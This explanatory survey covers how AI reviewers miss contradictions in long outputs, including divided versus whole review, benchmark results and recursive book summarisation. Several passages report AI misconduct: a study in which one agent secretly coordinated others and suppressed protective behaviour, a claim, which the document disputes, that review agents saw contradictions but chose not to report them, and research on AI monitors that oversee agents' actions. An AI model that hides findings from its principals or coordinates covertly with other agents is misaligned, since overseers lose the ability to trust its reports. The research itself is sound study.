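# Flaws in long AI outputs that only become visible when the whole is read

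## Errors in the parts and errors in the whole

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can now write reports, contracts, stories and software that run to hundreds of pages. A *local error* in such an output, such as a wrong date or a misspelt name, is one that a reviewer can recognise from one part of the output, given the outside facts needed to check it. A *global error* lies in how parts of the output relate, and each part could pass when checked alone. For example, a contract may grant a right in its third section and take it away in its thirtieth. Both clauses can be well drafted, so a lawyer would have to read them together to find the error.

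Global errors matter because people seldom check a long output as a whole. The usual method is *divided review*, in which reviewers check the output in pieces and their verdicts are combined. The pieces may be chapters, sentences or single code changes, and the reviewers may be people or other language models. A *combination rule*, commonly an average or "all must pass", turns the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) describes divided review as increasingly the default in commercial AI systems, which split a document among several copies of a model, usually out of the user's sight, and return a single report. The alternative is *whole reading*, in which one reviewer gets the entire output at once.

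### Why reviewers work in pieces

An AI model can write a long text much faster than a person can read it. Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched in 2026, can write up to 128,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) in one output, at about 53 tokens a second, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word, that is 96,000 words, about the length of a novel, in about 40 minutes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading the whole output once would take almost seven hours.

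Checking claims takes longer than reading them. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each went through 20 records of AI research agents at work, about 8,800 actions and claims in all. At 10 to 20 seconds each, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours. Harder claims take far longer, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single claim in a research report can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. They also had PhD-level specialists check claims in their own fields, with claims whose answers were known hidden among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they ruled on evidence presented by AI checkers.

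Software teams face the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company whose developers used AI to roughly double their output of code changes. The load on each human reviewer also doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

Many organisations therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades an output or finds errors in it. Time doesn't limit a judge much, but models handle long inputs less well than short ones. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on tasks such as retrieval and multi-step reasoning, with inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens long. The models scored on average 24.3% lower over the full range than on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%, while one version of GLM-4.7 dropped by 60.5%.

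Those tasks did not include proofreading, but older evidence on error detection points the same way. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in Chinese financial documents and asked models to find them. As the documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words, the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, fell from about 40% to 17%. The models were of the GPT-4o and Qwen3 generation, so the scores are out of date, though the decline with length may still hold.

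*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a steeper fall in another small test, but the result is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 18 of 30 planted errors in two small batches of documents but only 4 of 144 in six larger ones, where it instead reported items that had not been planted. The larger batches held eight documents each and one of the small ones held seven, so the number of documents read at once can hardly explain the drop.

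Part of the loss may come from models' tendency to write short answers rather than from how they read. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the errors in translated documents. Its answer for a whole document was about 300 tokens long, but its answers for the same document fed in one segment at a time totaled about 1,000. They compared this with ordinary chat, where 99% of replies stay under 516 tokens, so a full list of the errors in a long document is longer than the answers these models usually give.

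Domhan and Zhu's remedy was to give the model the complete source and the complete translation, but ask it about one sentence at a time. This reduced the *judged span*, the stretch of output in which a reviewer is asked to find errors, to a single sentence. The *visible context*, everything the reviewer can consult while judging that span, still included both full texts. Error counts became much steadier across lengths. "Checking in pieces" can therefore mean shortening only the judged span or shortening the visible context as well, and only the second cuts the reviewer off from the rest of the document.

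Reviewers also divide a text to find out where the errors are. An overall mark of 80% doesn't show an editor what to correct. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) cite the need to pinpoint inaccuracies as the reason many evaluation tools break a text into *atomic facts*. These are short statements that each carry one piece of information and are checked alone. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" yields one atomic fact about her birthplace and another about her prizes. Either can be wrong without the other, and a tool can identify which one is.

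### Five kinds of global error

| Kind | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Contradiction | The opening text of a financial report puts growth in passenger numbers at 10.9%, and a later table puts it at 5.7%. |
| Misleading order | A summary places a woman's outing before her partner's violence, which really came first, so that the outing seems to have provoked it. |
| Drift | "May help some patients" turns into "helps patients" over six rounds of editing. |
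| Omission | A clinical note lists every drug correctly and leaves out the patient's allergy to one of them. |
| Poor overall structure | Ten sound chapters each explain the same background, and none answers the question in the title. |

The growth figures come from a benchmark by He, Gu and colleagues, and the reordered story comes from one by Zheng and colleagues. A *cross-section contradiction* is a conflict between statements in distant sections that cannot all be true. *Drift* is gradual change in a claim, document or design over successive passages or versions, with each step small enough to be accepted. The parts that don't fit together may be Tuesday's draft and Friday's draft, so someone who reads only the latest version may find nothing wrong, even if they read all of it.

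Omissions differ from other errors because they leave no faulty passage to point to. Domhan and Zhu concede that their sentence-by-sentence method cannot penalise a translation for dropping a whole sentence. The model is given the full source, but the missing sentence is never one of the spans it judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that LLM judges more generally check what a text contains and overlook what is missing. Human readers are not reliable either. In the published studies that the same paper cites, people caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, depending on the task and on whether they could consult the source as they read.

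### A conflict that no pair contains

Comparing every section with every other would not expose all contradictions. Suppose a report gives a project a budget of 4 million, and three distant sections commit separate parts of it, with 1.5 million for staff, 1.8 million for equipment and 1.2 million for training. Any two of these four statements are compatible, but the commitments total 4.5 million, so all four cannot hold.

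The four statements conflict only when all of them are taken together. No two conflict, because each of the three sums is below the 4 million budget and the sums don't contradict each other. No three conflict either. The budget covers staff and equipment with 0.7 million left over, and it covers any other two items with more left over. Without the budget, the three sums have no limit to exceed.

Logicians call such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that the group is inconsistent but removing any one member makes the rest consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the budget is not an isolated case by showing how to build ever larger sets of claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

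Their most extreme construction uses parity, whether a number is odd or even. Suppose 39 sections of a maintenance log each record whether an engineer switched a valve between open and shut, and a fortieth states that the valve ended as it began. The log is consistent only if the number of switches is even. Changing any one of the 39 entries changes whether the log is consistent, so a reviewer who has read all the sections but one still cannot tell. Real documents rarely depend on every sentence in this way, but budgets, timetables and eligibility rules sometimes depend on four or five.

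### How much of a document comes before the same reader

If eight reviewers divide a forty-section report equally, each reads five sections. The report contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of sections. Each reviewer sees both sections of 10 pairs, so the eight reviewers together cover 80 pairs, about 10% of the total. The share falls quickly for groups of three or more sections.

| Sections that conflict together | Possible groups among 40 | Groups inside one of the eight batches | Share | Batches of five needed to cover every group |
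| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 780 | 80 | 10.3% | at least 80 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 80 | 0.8% | at least 1,016 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 40 | 0.04% | at least 18,800 |

If the four budget statements fell into four sections at random, the chance that one reviewer would receive them all is about 1 in 2,300. Random placement is also a generous assumption, because reviewers normally take consecutive sections. The 10% of pairs that a single reviewer reads are therefore sections close together, and no single reviewer would see a clash between section 3 and section 30.

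The last column follows from a counting argument. Forty sections form 780 pairs, and a batch of five contains 10 pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 78 batches. Counting by section raises this minimum to 80. Each section has to appear with 39 others, four at a time, so it needs at least ten batches. Forty sections appearing ten times each fill 400 places, which takes 80 batches at five places per batch. *Projective Covering Designs* states the general form of this lower bound, due to Schönheim, for groups of any size. The true number can be higher.

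With eighty batches, reviewers read every section ten times. For the 96,000-word output above, that takes about 67 hours for the reading alone, compared with seven for one person who reads it straight through.

False alarms add work because someone has to look into each one. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of real errors found, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items wrongly flagged. Fukui measured both by giving models documents with planted contradictions and copies of the same documents without them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, checking 780 pairs produces about eight false alarms in a report with no contradictions. If the mistakes are independent, such a report gets through with no false alarms only about once in 2,500 times. If the report has one real contradiction and the reviewer has a 90% detection rate, roughly one alarm in nine or ten is genuine.

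Sections are also a coarse unit for counting comparisons, since each contains many claims. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan count pairs of individual claims and get 435 comparisons for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. A forty-section report with ten claims in each section would need 79,800 comparisons by the same method.

### The test for blindness by construction

The problems so far have been the effort a review takes and the chance that it misses a flaw. Some divided reviews have a worse problem, which more effort of the same kind cannot fix.

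Write c₁, …, cₙ for the chunks of a text, v(c) for the verdict a reviewer gives on one chunk seen alone, and g for the combination rule. The outcome of the review is then

g(v(c₁), …, v(cₙ)).

Suppose one text is flawed and another is sound, but each chunk of the flawed text receives the same verdict as the matching chunk of the sound one. Then g has the same input in both cases, so it must pass both texts or reject both. This is true whether g is an average, a unanimity rule or a powerful language model that reads the list of verdicts. The review is *blind by construction* to the flaw, meaning that it can't distinguish a flawed output from a sound one because their parts receive the same verdicts, however accurate those verdicts are.

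Suppose the training budget is 1.2 million in the flawed report and 0.5 million in the sound version, which brings the sound version's total budget to 3.8 million. If each reviewer can answer only "error" or "no error", the reviewers will correctly mark every section of both reports "no error".

What the reviewers report back matters as much as what they read. If each reported how much its section spends, a rule that adds up the amounts would catch the overspend. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of finding the second-smallest number in a list too long for one reader. Suppose one worker holds 3 and 9 and another holds 5 and 7. If each returns the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the combiner receives 9 and 7. It can't work out that the answer is 5, because it would receive the same numbers if the 5 were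 a 6. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the combiner can find the answer. This fix works because someone knew beforehand which details the final step would need. Nobody reviewing an arbitrary report knows that, so a reviewer may leave out a detail needed to find an error. A book summary built from chapter summaries can lose needed details in the same way.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a measure. They compare the score of a divided system with that of a perfect answer and write the ratio as a product of three factors:

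ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model).

The task factor, ρ(task), is the score that would remain if every worker returned the best possible report in the agreed format and an ideal combiner put the reports together. The aggregator factor reflects what a real combiner loses on those ideal reports, and the model factor reflects the loss from the workers' own mistakes. Better models can raise the aggregator and model factors but not the task factor, which depends on the task and the report format. Blindness by construction belongs to the task factor, although ρ(task) is graded and the blindness test gives a yes-or-no answer about a pair of texts.

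Repeated readings help when a reviewer misses an error by chance. If a reviewer catches a certain kind of contradiction 60% of the time with both passages in view, three independent readings catch it about 94% of the time. Readings by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. Repeated readings don't help a blind review. Even if its verdicts vary from run to run, it flags the flawed text exactly as often as the sound twin, so its detection rate can rise only if its false-positive rate rises too.

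In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) state the general principle that a judge is fit for a task if any two cases that call for different verdicts also look different in the material it receives. However capable a judge is, it cannot distinguish two cases if its input is the same for both. In their example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant with three retrieved passages answered that the passages did not settle the matter. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

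By the definitions used here that is a local error, since the judge lacked an outside source and not another part of the output, but the same reasoning applies to a missing section. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one collection of fact-checking tests, the judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge made very little difference by comparison. The scores without the source are a little above chance because a judge can draw on its general knowledge. Flawed texts may contain similar clues, such as a clause that looks odd even by itself, and a review that picks up on them is weak but not strictly blind.

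A checker that sees the related parts together is no longer blind to the flaw, because a single verdict v covers them all and can differ between the flawed text and the sound one. The checker doesn't need to see everything. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the detection that the full source allowed. But it is hard to know which parts are related before anyone has noticed that they clash. Reading the whole avoids that problem but brings the losses that come with length.

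Those losses can be large even on short material. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan gave models sets of about 30 claims, including a few planted contradictions, and asked for the largest consistent subset in one go. On claims from the fact-checking collection VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept.

The model then searched step by step. It judged whether a group of claims was consistent and split an inconsistent group in two. If each half was consistent on its own, it held one half in view while narrowing down the other. The share of sound claims kept rose to 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 57% to 97% on the same material, but on claims from a second collection, FEVER, it did slightly better with the single reading, 98% against 96%. All the conflicts planted in the VitaminC sets were between two claims, so the gains there do not show how well the method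 would work on a conflict like the one in the budget.

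## Contradictions between sections assigned to different reviewers

In May 2026, Fukui published an experiment on how many cross-section contradictions AI reviewers find when each is responsible for only part of a document. The four long test documents were an investment fund prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, a technical specification for a clinical platform, and another for a cloud service. Each contained four planted contradictions. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, and another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

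The experiment compared two arrangements. In one, a single AI agent reviewed the whole document. In the other, five agents running on the same model each reviewed a fixed set of sections, with no overlap. For an eight-section document, the sets were sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. The system then merged the five reviews into one report. According to the paper, no agent knew that the others existed.

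Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the reports with an answer key. A contradiction counted as found only if the report stated that the two sections conflicted. The divided results come from 40 reports per model, each with four contradictions to find. Another 24 reports per model covered the clean copies.

| Model | Found by one agent with the whole document | Found by five agents with assigned sections | False alarms on clean copies, five agents |
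| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
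| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

The "cliff" in the paper's title is the drop between the first two columns of figures. Llama found almost nothing in either arrangement, so its detection rate had little room to fall. Every other model's detection rate fell by at least two-thirds. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped Opus 4.7, but it still scored far below what it had scored with the whole document.

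### The "fingerprint"

The title's "design fingerprint" concerns false alarms. A reviewer can find more contradictions because it has become better at telling flawed documents from clean ones, or because it has become readier to report a problem in any document. Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

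d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The sensitivity d′ is zero when the reviewer does no better than chance. The criterion c is high when the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before reporting anything.

With five agents, Opus 4.7 with reasoning found nearly five times as many contradictions as Sonnet 4.5, but it was hardly better at telling flawed text from clean text (d′ of 0.66 versus 0.59). Most of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a contradiction (c of 0.96 versus 1.86). On clean copies, the number of reports with at least one false alarm rose from 1 in 24 with Sonnet to 6 in 24 with Opus.

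Fukui attributes the shift to Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make its models behave well, and treats the Claude models as five increasing levels of it. The evidence for that is weak. The five "generations" are four models, since Opus 4.7 appears twice, and its largest gain came from switching reasoning on. The models also differ in size and general ability. The criterion didn't fall at every step, rising from 1.86 to 2.03 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Outside Anthropic, only Gemini did better than chance in the divided arrangement, so only one other model has a meaningful criterion.

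### Did dividing the document cause the drop?

The most obvious problem, found before submission, was that the section labels used to assign each agent's sections came from an earlier experiment and didn't match the four documents. Fukui then repeated part of the study on two of the documents, using Opus 4.7 with reasoning off, correct labels, and the two halves of each contradiction assigned to different agents. The single agent found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) and the five agents found 12 (15.0%), so wrong labels can't explain the drop in detection.

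The rerun also provides weak evidence that how the sections are divided among agents matters. The five agents found 25% of the contradictions in the clinical specification but only 5% in the prospectus. The proposed explanation is that the corrected assignment could give the same agent both halves of some clinical contradictions. That would fit the theory well, but it is hard to reconcile with the statement that a check had confirmed all eight contradictions were split between agents.

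In one run on the licence agreement, the merged report named none of the four contradictions. Yet one agent wrote in its private notes that the pattern in the contract appears only "when you stack §3 next to §8 next to §11". An agent confined to one or two sections couldn't have made that comparison unless the others had told it what theirs contained, and the transcripts do show the agents talking as a group. The assignment seems to have limited what each agent judged while leaving some of the rest of the document visible to it, so the setup probably didn't prevent the agents from seeing contradictions between sections.

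Fukui concludes from the private notes that the agents saw the contradictions and didn't care enough to report them. But the notes describe a contract whose terms all favour the same party. A contract can be one-sided without contradicting itself, so an agent that noticed the one-sidedness didn't necessarily notice the contradictions.

One difference between the arrangements is the group discussion, which a single reviewer does not have. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), five agents with names and personalities reviewed a specification over 15 turns, and in some runs one of them, "Emma", secretly coordinated the rest. The agents' output in the later experiment includes questions about why Emma is absent, so much of this set-up probably carried over.

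Still, the discussion doesn't stop agents from finding errors in general. The specification in the earlier study had three planted errors, each within a single section. One was a paragraph that required data to reach users within a second and also to wait for a daily batch. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents found each error in 98% to 100% of 125 runs. The scoring was lenient because it counted keywords, but these rates are still far above 5.6%.

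The judge also read only the first 8,000 characters of each report. If a report merged from five reviews is longer than one written by a single agent, the judge would leave more of it unread and count any contradiction identified only in that part as missed.

The drop is large and consistent across models, so dividing the document is still the most likely cause of most of it. The main comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the discussion, the merging or the cut. A cleaner test would assign the whole document to all five agents and keep everything else the same.

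### Why a detection rate needs a false-positive rate

The published tables give false alarms only for the five agents. The single agent found far more contradictions, but the tables don't show how many it would have reported in a clean document. This gap matters less for the detection counts, because vague complaints don't count as detections under the answer key. Still, a person acting on the reports would want to know how often the single agent raises false alarms.

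Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, show how misleading a detection rate can be by itself. They studied AI monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions, such as refunds and database changes, before the agent carries them out. They built pairs of plans that were identical except that the last action was wrong in one of them. A monitor judged each plan separately, seeing only the last action or the last two, three, five or eight. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on retail tasks:

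| Actions reviewed at once | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

The monitor rejected nearly everything when it reviewed eight actions at once, which makes eight look like the best choice to someone who reads only the second column. All six monitors in the study separated good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed one or two actions, both here and on a second set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference fell from 0.953 with one retail action to zero with eight, where it rejected every plan.

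The main cause was missing information, not length. In the longer reviews none of the earlier actions had run yet, so the monitor didn't have their results. When Han and colleagues supplied those results to the Llama monitor, the share of good eight-action plans it rejected fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the difference rose to 0.490. Adding irrelevant text instead didn't help. The retail test had only 31 good plans, so the percentages are rough.

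A monitor can recognise a wrong refund from the action, the customer's request and the results so far. A short piece of a long document wouldn't include both section 3 and section 30, so its reader couldn't see a contradiction between them. The monitoring results therefore don't support reading documents in shorter pieces. The finding about missing information does apply to documents. The monitors rejected good plans when they lacked information, while most of the divided reviewers in the contradiction experiment said nothing.

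### One table or many searches

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. In one of the benchmark's four tasks, released in September 2026, a system receives 700 memos containing 2,500 statements. Fifteen memos contain a claim that conflicts with relationships established elsewhere, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly those fifteen.

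Each conflict involves three claims. Suppose one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another puts Ms. Lee on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third puts the Algebra 101 teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. If the teacher has only one slot, any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. To build the packets, the researchers generated 450 basic facts, combined pairs of them into 440 further claims, and changed 15 of those claims to make them false. The basic facts that contradict each false claim stay in the packet.

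A system could search for memos related to each suspicious claim. Starting from the Friday memo, it would search for "Algebra 101" and find that Ms. Lee teaches the course. The Monday memo never mentions algebra, so finding it takes a second search for "Ms. Lee". Nothing marks the Friday memo as suspicious beforehand, so the system has to repeat this process for hundreds of claims. It ends up rereading the same memos and may run out of budget before it has checked every claim.

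The alternative is to read everything once and enter each fact in a table, such as "Algebra 101, teacher, Ms. Lee" and "Ms. Lee, slot, Monday 9 a.m." A short program can then follow the chain from course to teacher to slot and compare the result with the slot given in the third memo. Every check can use every fact, and checking one more claim takes almost no extra work.

Pham and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model reads and which tools it can use.

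| Harness | How it handled the memos | Packets solved exactly | Cost per packet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Read the whole packet directly | 44% | $1.17 |
| mini-swe-agent | Built one table and checked it with a program | 100% | $0.58 |
| RLM | Sent pieces to further model calls and combined the results | 92% | $7.23 |
| OpenCode | Often reread the packet or checked overlapping groups of memos | 10% | $3.11 |
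| ReAct | Searched for memos with similar meaning | 6% | $2.77 |

The low scores may look worse than they are because a packet counts only if the reader finds all fifteen false memos. A reader that found each one 95% of the time, independently and without false alarms, would succeed on only 46% of packets. Direct reading, which scored 44%, could therefore be quite good at spotting individual conflicts.

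RLM splits the material into pieces, much as the five agents did, but it still solved 92% of packets, presumably because its model calls returned enough detail for the final step to compare. It cost about twelve times as much as the table.

Mini-swe-agent, the harness that built the table, did not help every model equally. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0% to 64% with it and GLM-5.3 from 0% to 58%, but Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 0%. On the benchmark's other three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with the harness than by reading directly, sometimes only slightly. The memos also suit a table unusually well because the researchers generated them from structured facts. A clause such as "Subject to section 12, and except where the parties agree otherwise" is much harder to enter in a row.

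Several agents can also build a shared record of their findings. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in each of 16 collections of software documentation. Their agents published short notes that any other agent could search. With Claude Sonnet 5 and 320 passages per collection, one agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight found 57.5%.

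How the agents shared their work made a large difference. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 160 passages, detection using searchable notes rose from 4.1% with one agent to 29.4% with sixteen. Two rival systems that showed every agent the whole group's output never exceeded 7%, whatever the number of agents. However, Qi and colleagues did not penalise false reports, so part of the gain from extra agents may come from extra guesses.

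### Links between distant clauses

Contracts already contain some of the links that a reviewer needs, because clauses refer to one another by number. *ContraVis* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) uses these references to draw a graph of a contract. Each point is a paragraph, and a line joins two paragraphs if one cites the other or if a language model's numerical representations of them are similar enough. The system gives GPT-4.1 the paragraphs and these links and asks it to find contradictions, which a lawyer then checks.

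They tested it on four real contracts with five planted contradictions each, and compared it with the same model reading the plain text.

| Contract length | Found in plain text | False alarms, plain text | Found with the graph | False alarms with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
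| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 |

The graph raised the number of planted contradictions found from 8 to 15 out of 20, and false alarms from 6 to 13. With or without it, a little over half of the reported items were planted contradictions. A lawyer who would rather check a false alarm than miss a conflict would use the graph.

The comparison is biased towards the graph, though, because the planted contradictions sit where the system has the most links to follow. The researchers picked the best-connected paragraphs in the same kind of graph and had GPT-4.1 write a conflict using the paragraphs linked to them. Real contradictions may lie between clauses that neither cite nor resemble each other, and nobody has tested the graph on those.

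Sante and colleagues also argue against chunking (reviewing a text in fixed-size pieces) because it can separate conflicting clauses. They illustrate this with a diagram but did not run a chunked system, so their results don't measure the loss from chunking. The fall from 3 of 5 to 1 of 5 in plain text came from reading the text whole. Xu and colleagues found that such losses can grow more than proportionally with input length.

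*LegalWiz* (2025), an earlier system for legal documents, compares statements in pairs. A small, cheap model first estimates whether two statements conflict, and GPT-4o then checks the pairs marked as contradictory or uncertain. This keeps the cost of the comparisons manageable, but GPT-4o never checks a pair that the small model wrongly passes with high confidence. The method would also pass all three memos about Ms. Lee, since no two of them conflict.

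One of the lawyers who tried ContraVis noticed that it sometimes reported a rule and its exception as a contradiction. The licence agreement in Fukui's experiment has a similar planted "contradiction", in which one section caps indemnity at 200% and another leaves data breaches uncapped. Many contract lawyers would call that an ordinary exception, but a reviewer who read both clauses and saw no error would have been marked as missing one.

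### Finding the conflict as well as reporting one

A reviewer can be right that a document contradicts itself but wrong about where. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores detecting a contradiction and locating it separately. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the flawed documents "inconsistent" and points to the right sentence in three-quarters of those. It has located the problem in only 60% of the flawed documents (0.80 × 0.75).

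Counting hits is not enough either, because a model that returned every sentence would never miss. In a document of 38 sentences with one faulty sentence, about the average in Tan and colleagues' test collection, that model's precision, the share of returned sentences that are faulty, would be under 3%. Tan and colleagues therefore report hits and precision together with recall, the share of faulty sentences that the model returned.

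They also propose a way to find more of the evidence. The model names the sentences it thinks are inconsistent, a program deletes them, and the model reads what remains. This repeats until the model finds nothing more. The model then reviews the collected sentences and discards the weak ones. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this method located evidence better overall than asking once, taking a vote over several answers or having the model criticise its own answer. It did not clearly improve decisions about whether a document was inconsistent at all.

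These documents were short, so the results don't show whether the method works across a hundred pages. Deletion can also hide part of a conflict that involves more than two statements. In the report with a budget of 4 million, a model might flag only the budget line. Once the program deletes that line, the three spending figures no longer conflict with anything, so nothing would lead the model to flag them on the next reading.

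## Book summaries built from chapter summaries

AI systems also divide long texts to write about them. In 2021 a book was far too long for a language model to read at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) worked around this limit in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on until a single summary remained. They also tested whether judging small pieces of a task lets people supervise AI on work too large for them to check directly.

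### How recursive summarization works

The average book went through four levels.

| Level | What the model read | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens from the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

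With each passage, the model also received as many earlier summaries as would fit, but nothing from later in the book.

Human labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and OpenAI used their choices to train the model further. The labelers could work quickly because every task was small. At the lowest level, reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5. At higher levels, a labeler read a dozen short summaries instead of the chapters they covered. Wu and colleagues estimated that each example would have cost over 50 times as much if labelers had needed to read the whole book.

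The labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above level 0 was a set of summaries. If a level 0 summary got an event wrong, a level 1 summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. When two summaries contradicted each other, the labeler couldn't check the book to see which was right. Wu and colleagues found the idea of letting labelers consult the original appealing, and thought it might have reduced the build-up of errors. They decided against it because their models could read so little at once and because it would have made the labelers' task harder.

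In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage doesn't, and the model wrote that the character was asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saw only the passage could reasonably accept that summary, because it would be correct if the same passage appeared in a chapter leading up to a proposal. Checking the summary against the passage therefore can't reveal this mistake, although anyone who had read the chapter could spot it from a single sentence of the summary.

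### What the full summaries were like

Wu and colleagues tested the finished system on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to the reading site Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries scored well below the human ones.

The full summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks. Errors add up because a fact from the book passes through four rounds of summarising. If each round kept 95% of the facts accurate, only 81% would be accurate at the end (0.95⁴), even though the labelers in each round would see 95% accuracy.

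The summaries often read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, from a version of the model trained only by imitation, moves from the brutality of politics to a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, and then to US policy in the Middle East. The reader never learns who Laura is. In theory, more training on the top-level summaries could fix this, but Wu and colleagues found such training difficult. Models trained on every level did no better than models trained only on the opening part of each book.

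Better training might not solve every problem. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may matter only at the end, long after the model has summarised that chapter without it. Themes can disappear too. Suppose each of the 200 passages in a novel contains one small sign that a woman resents her brother. The labelers' guidelines penalised trivial details, so a labeler would rightly mark down a summary that mentioned a cold look at breakfast. If every labeler judges their passage correctly in this way, all 200 summaries will leave out the resentment, and the final summary will lack the book's main theme.

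### Merging summaries or updating one

By 2023 models could follow instructions well enough to summarise books without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures using GPT-4. *Hierarchical merging* follows the method of Wu and colleagues but replaces the training with written instructions. In *incremental updating*, the model reads the chunks in order, revising a single running summary after each one and shortening it whenever it gets too long. Some systems that write long fiction use a similar running summary to keep track of the plot. Both procedures are still in use, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses them for books that exceed a model's input limit.

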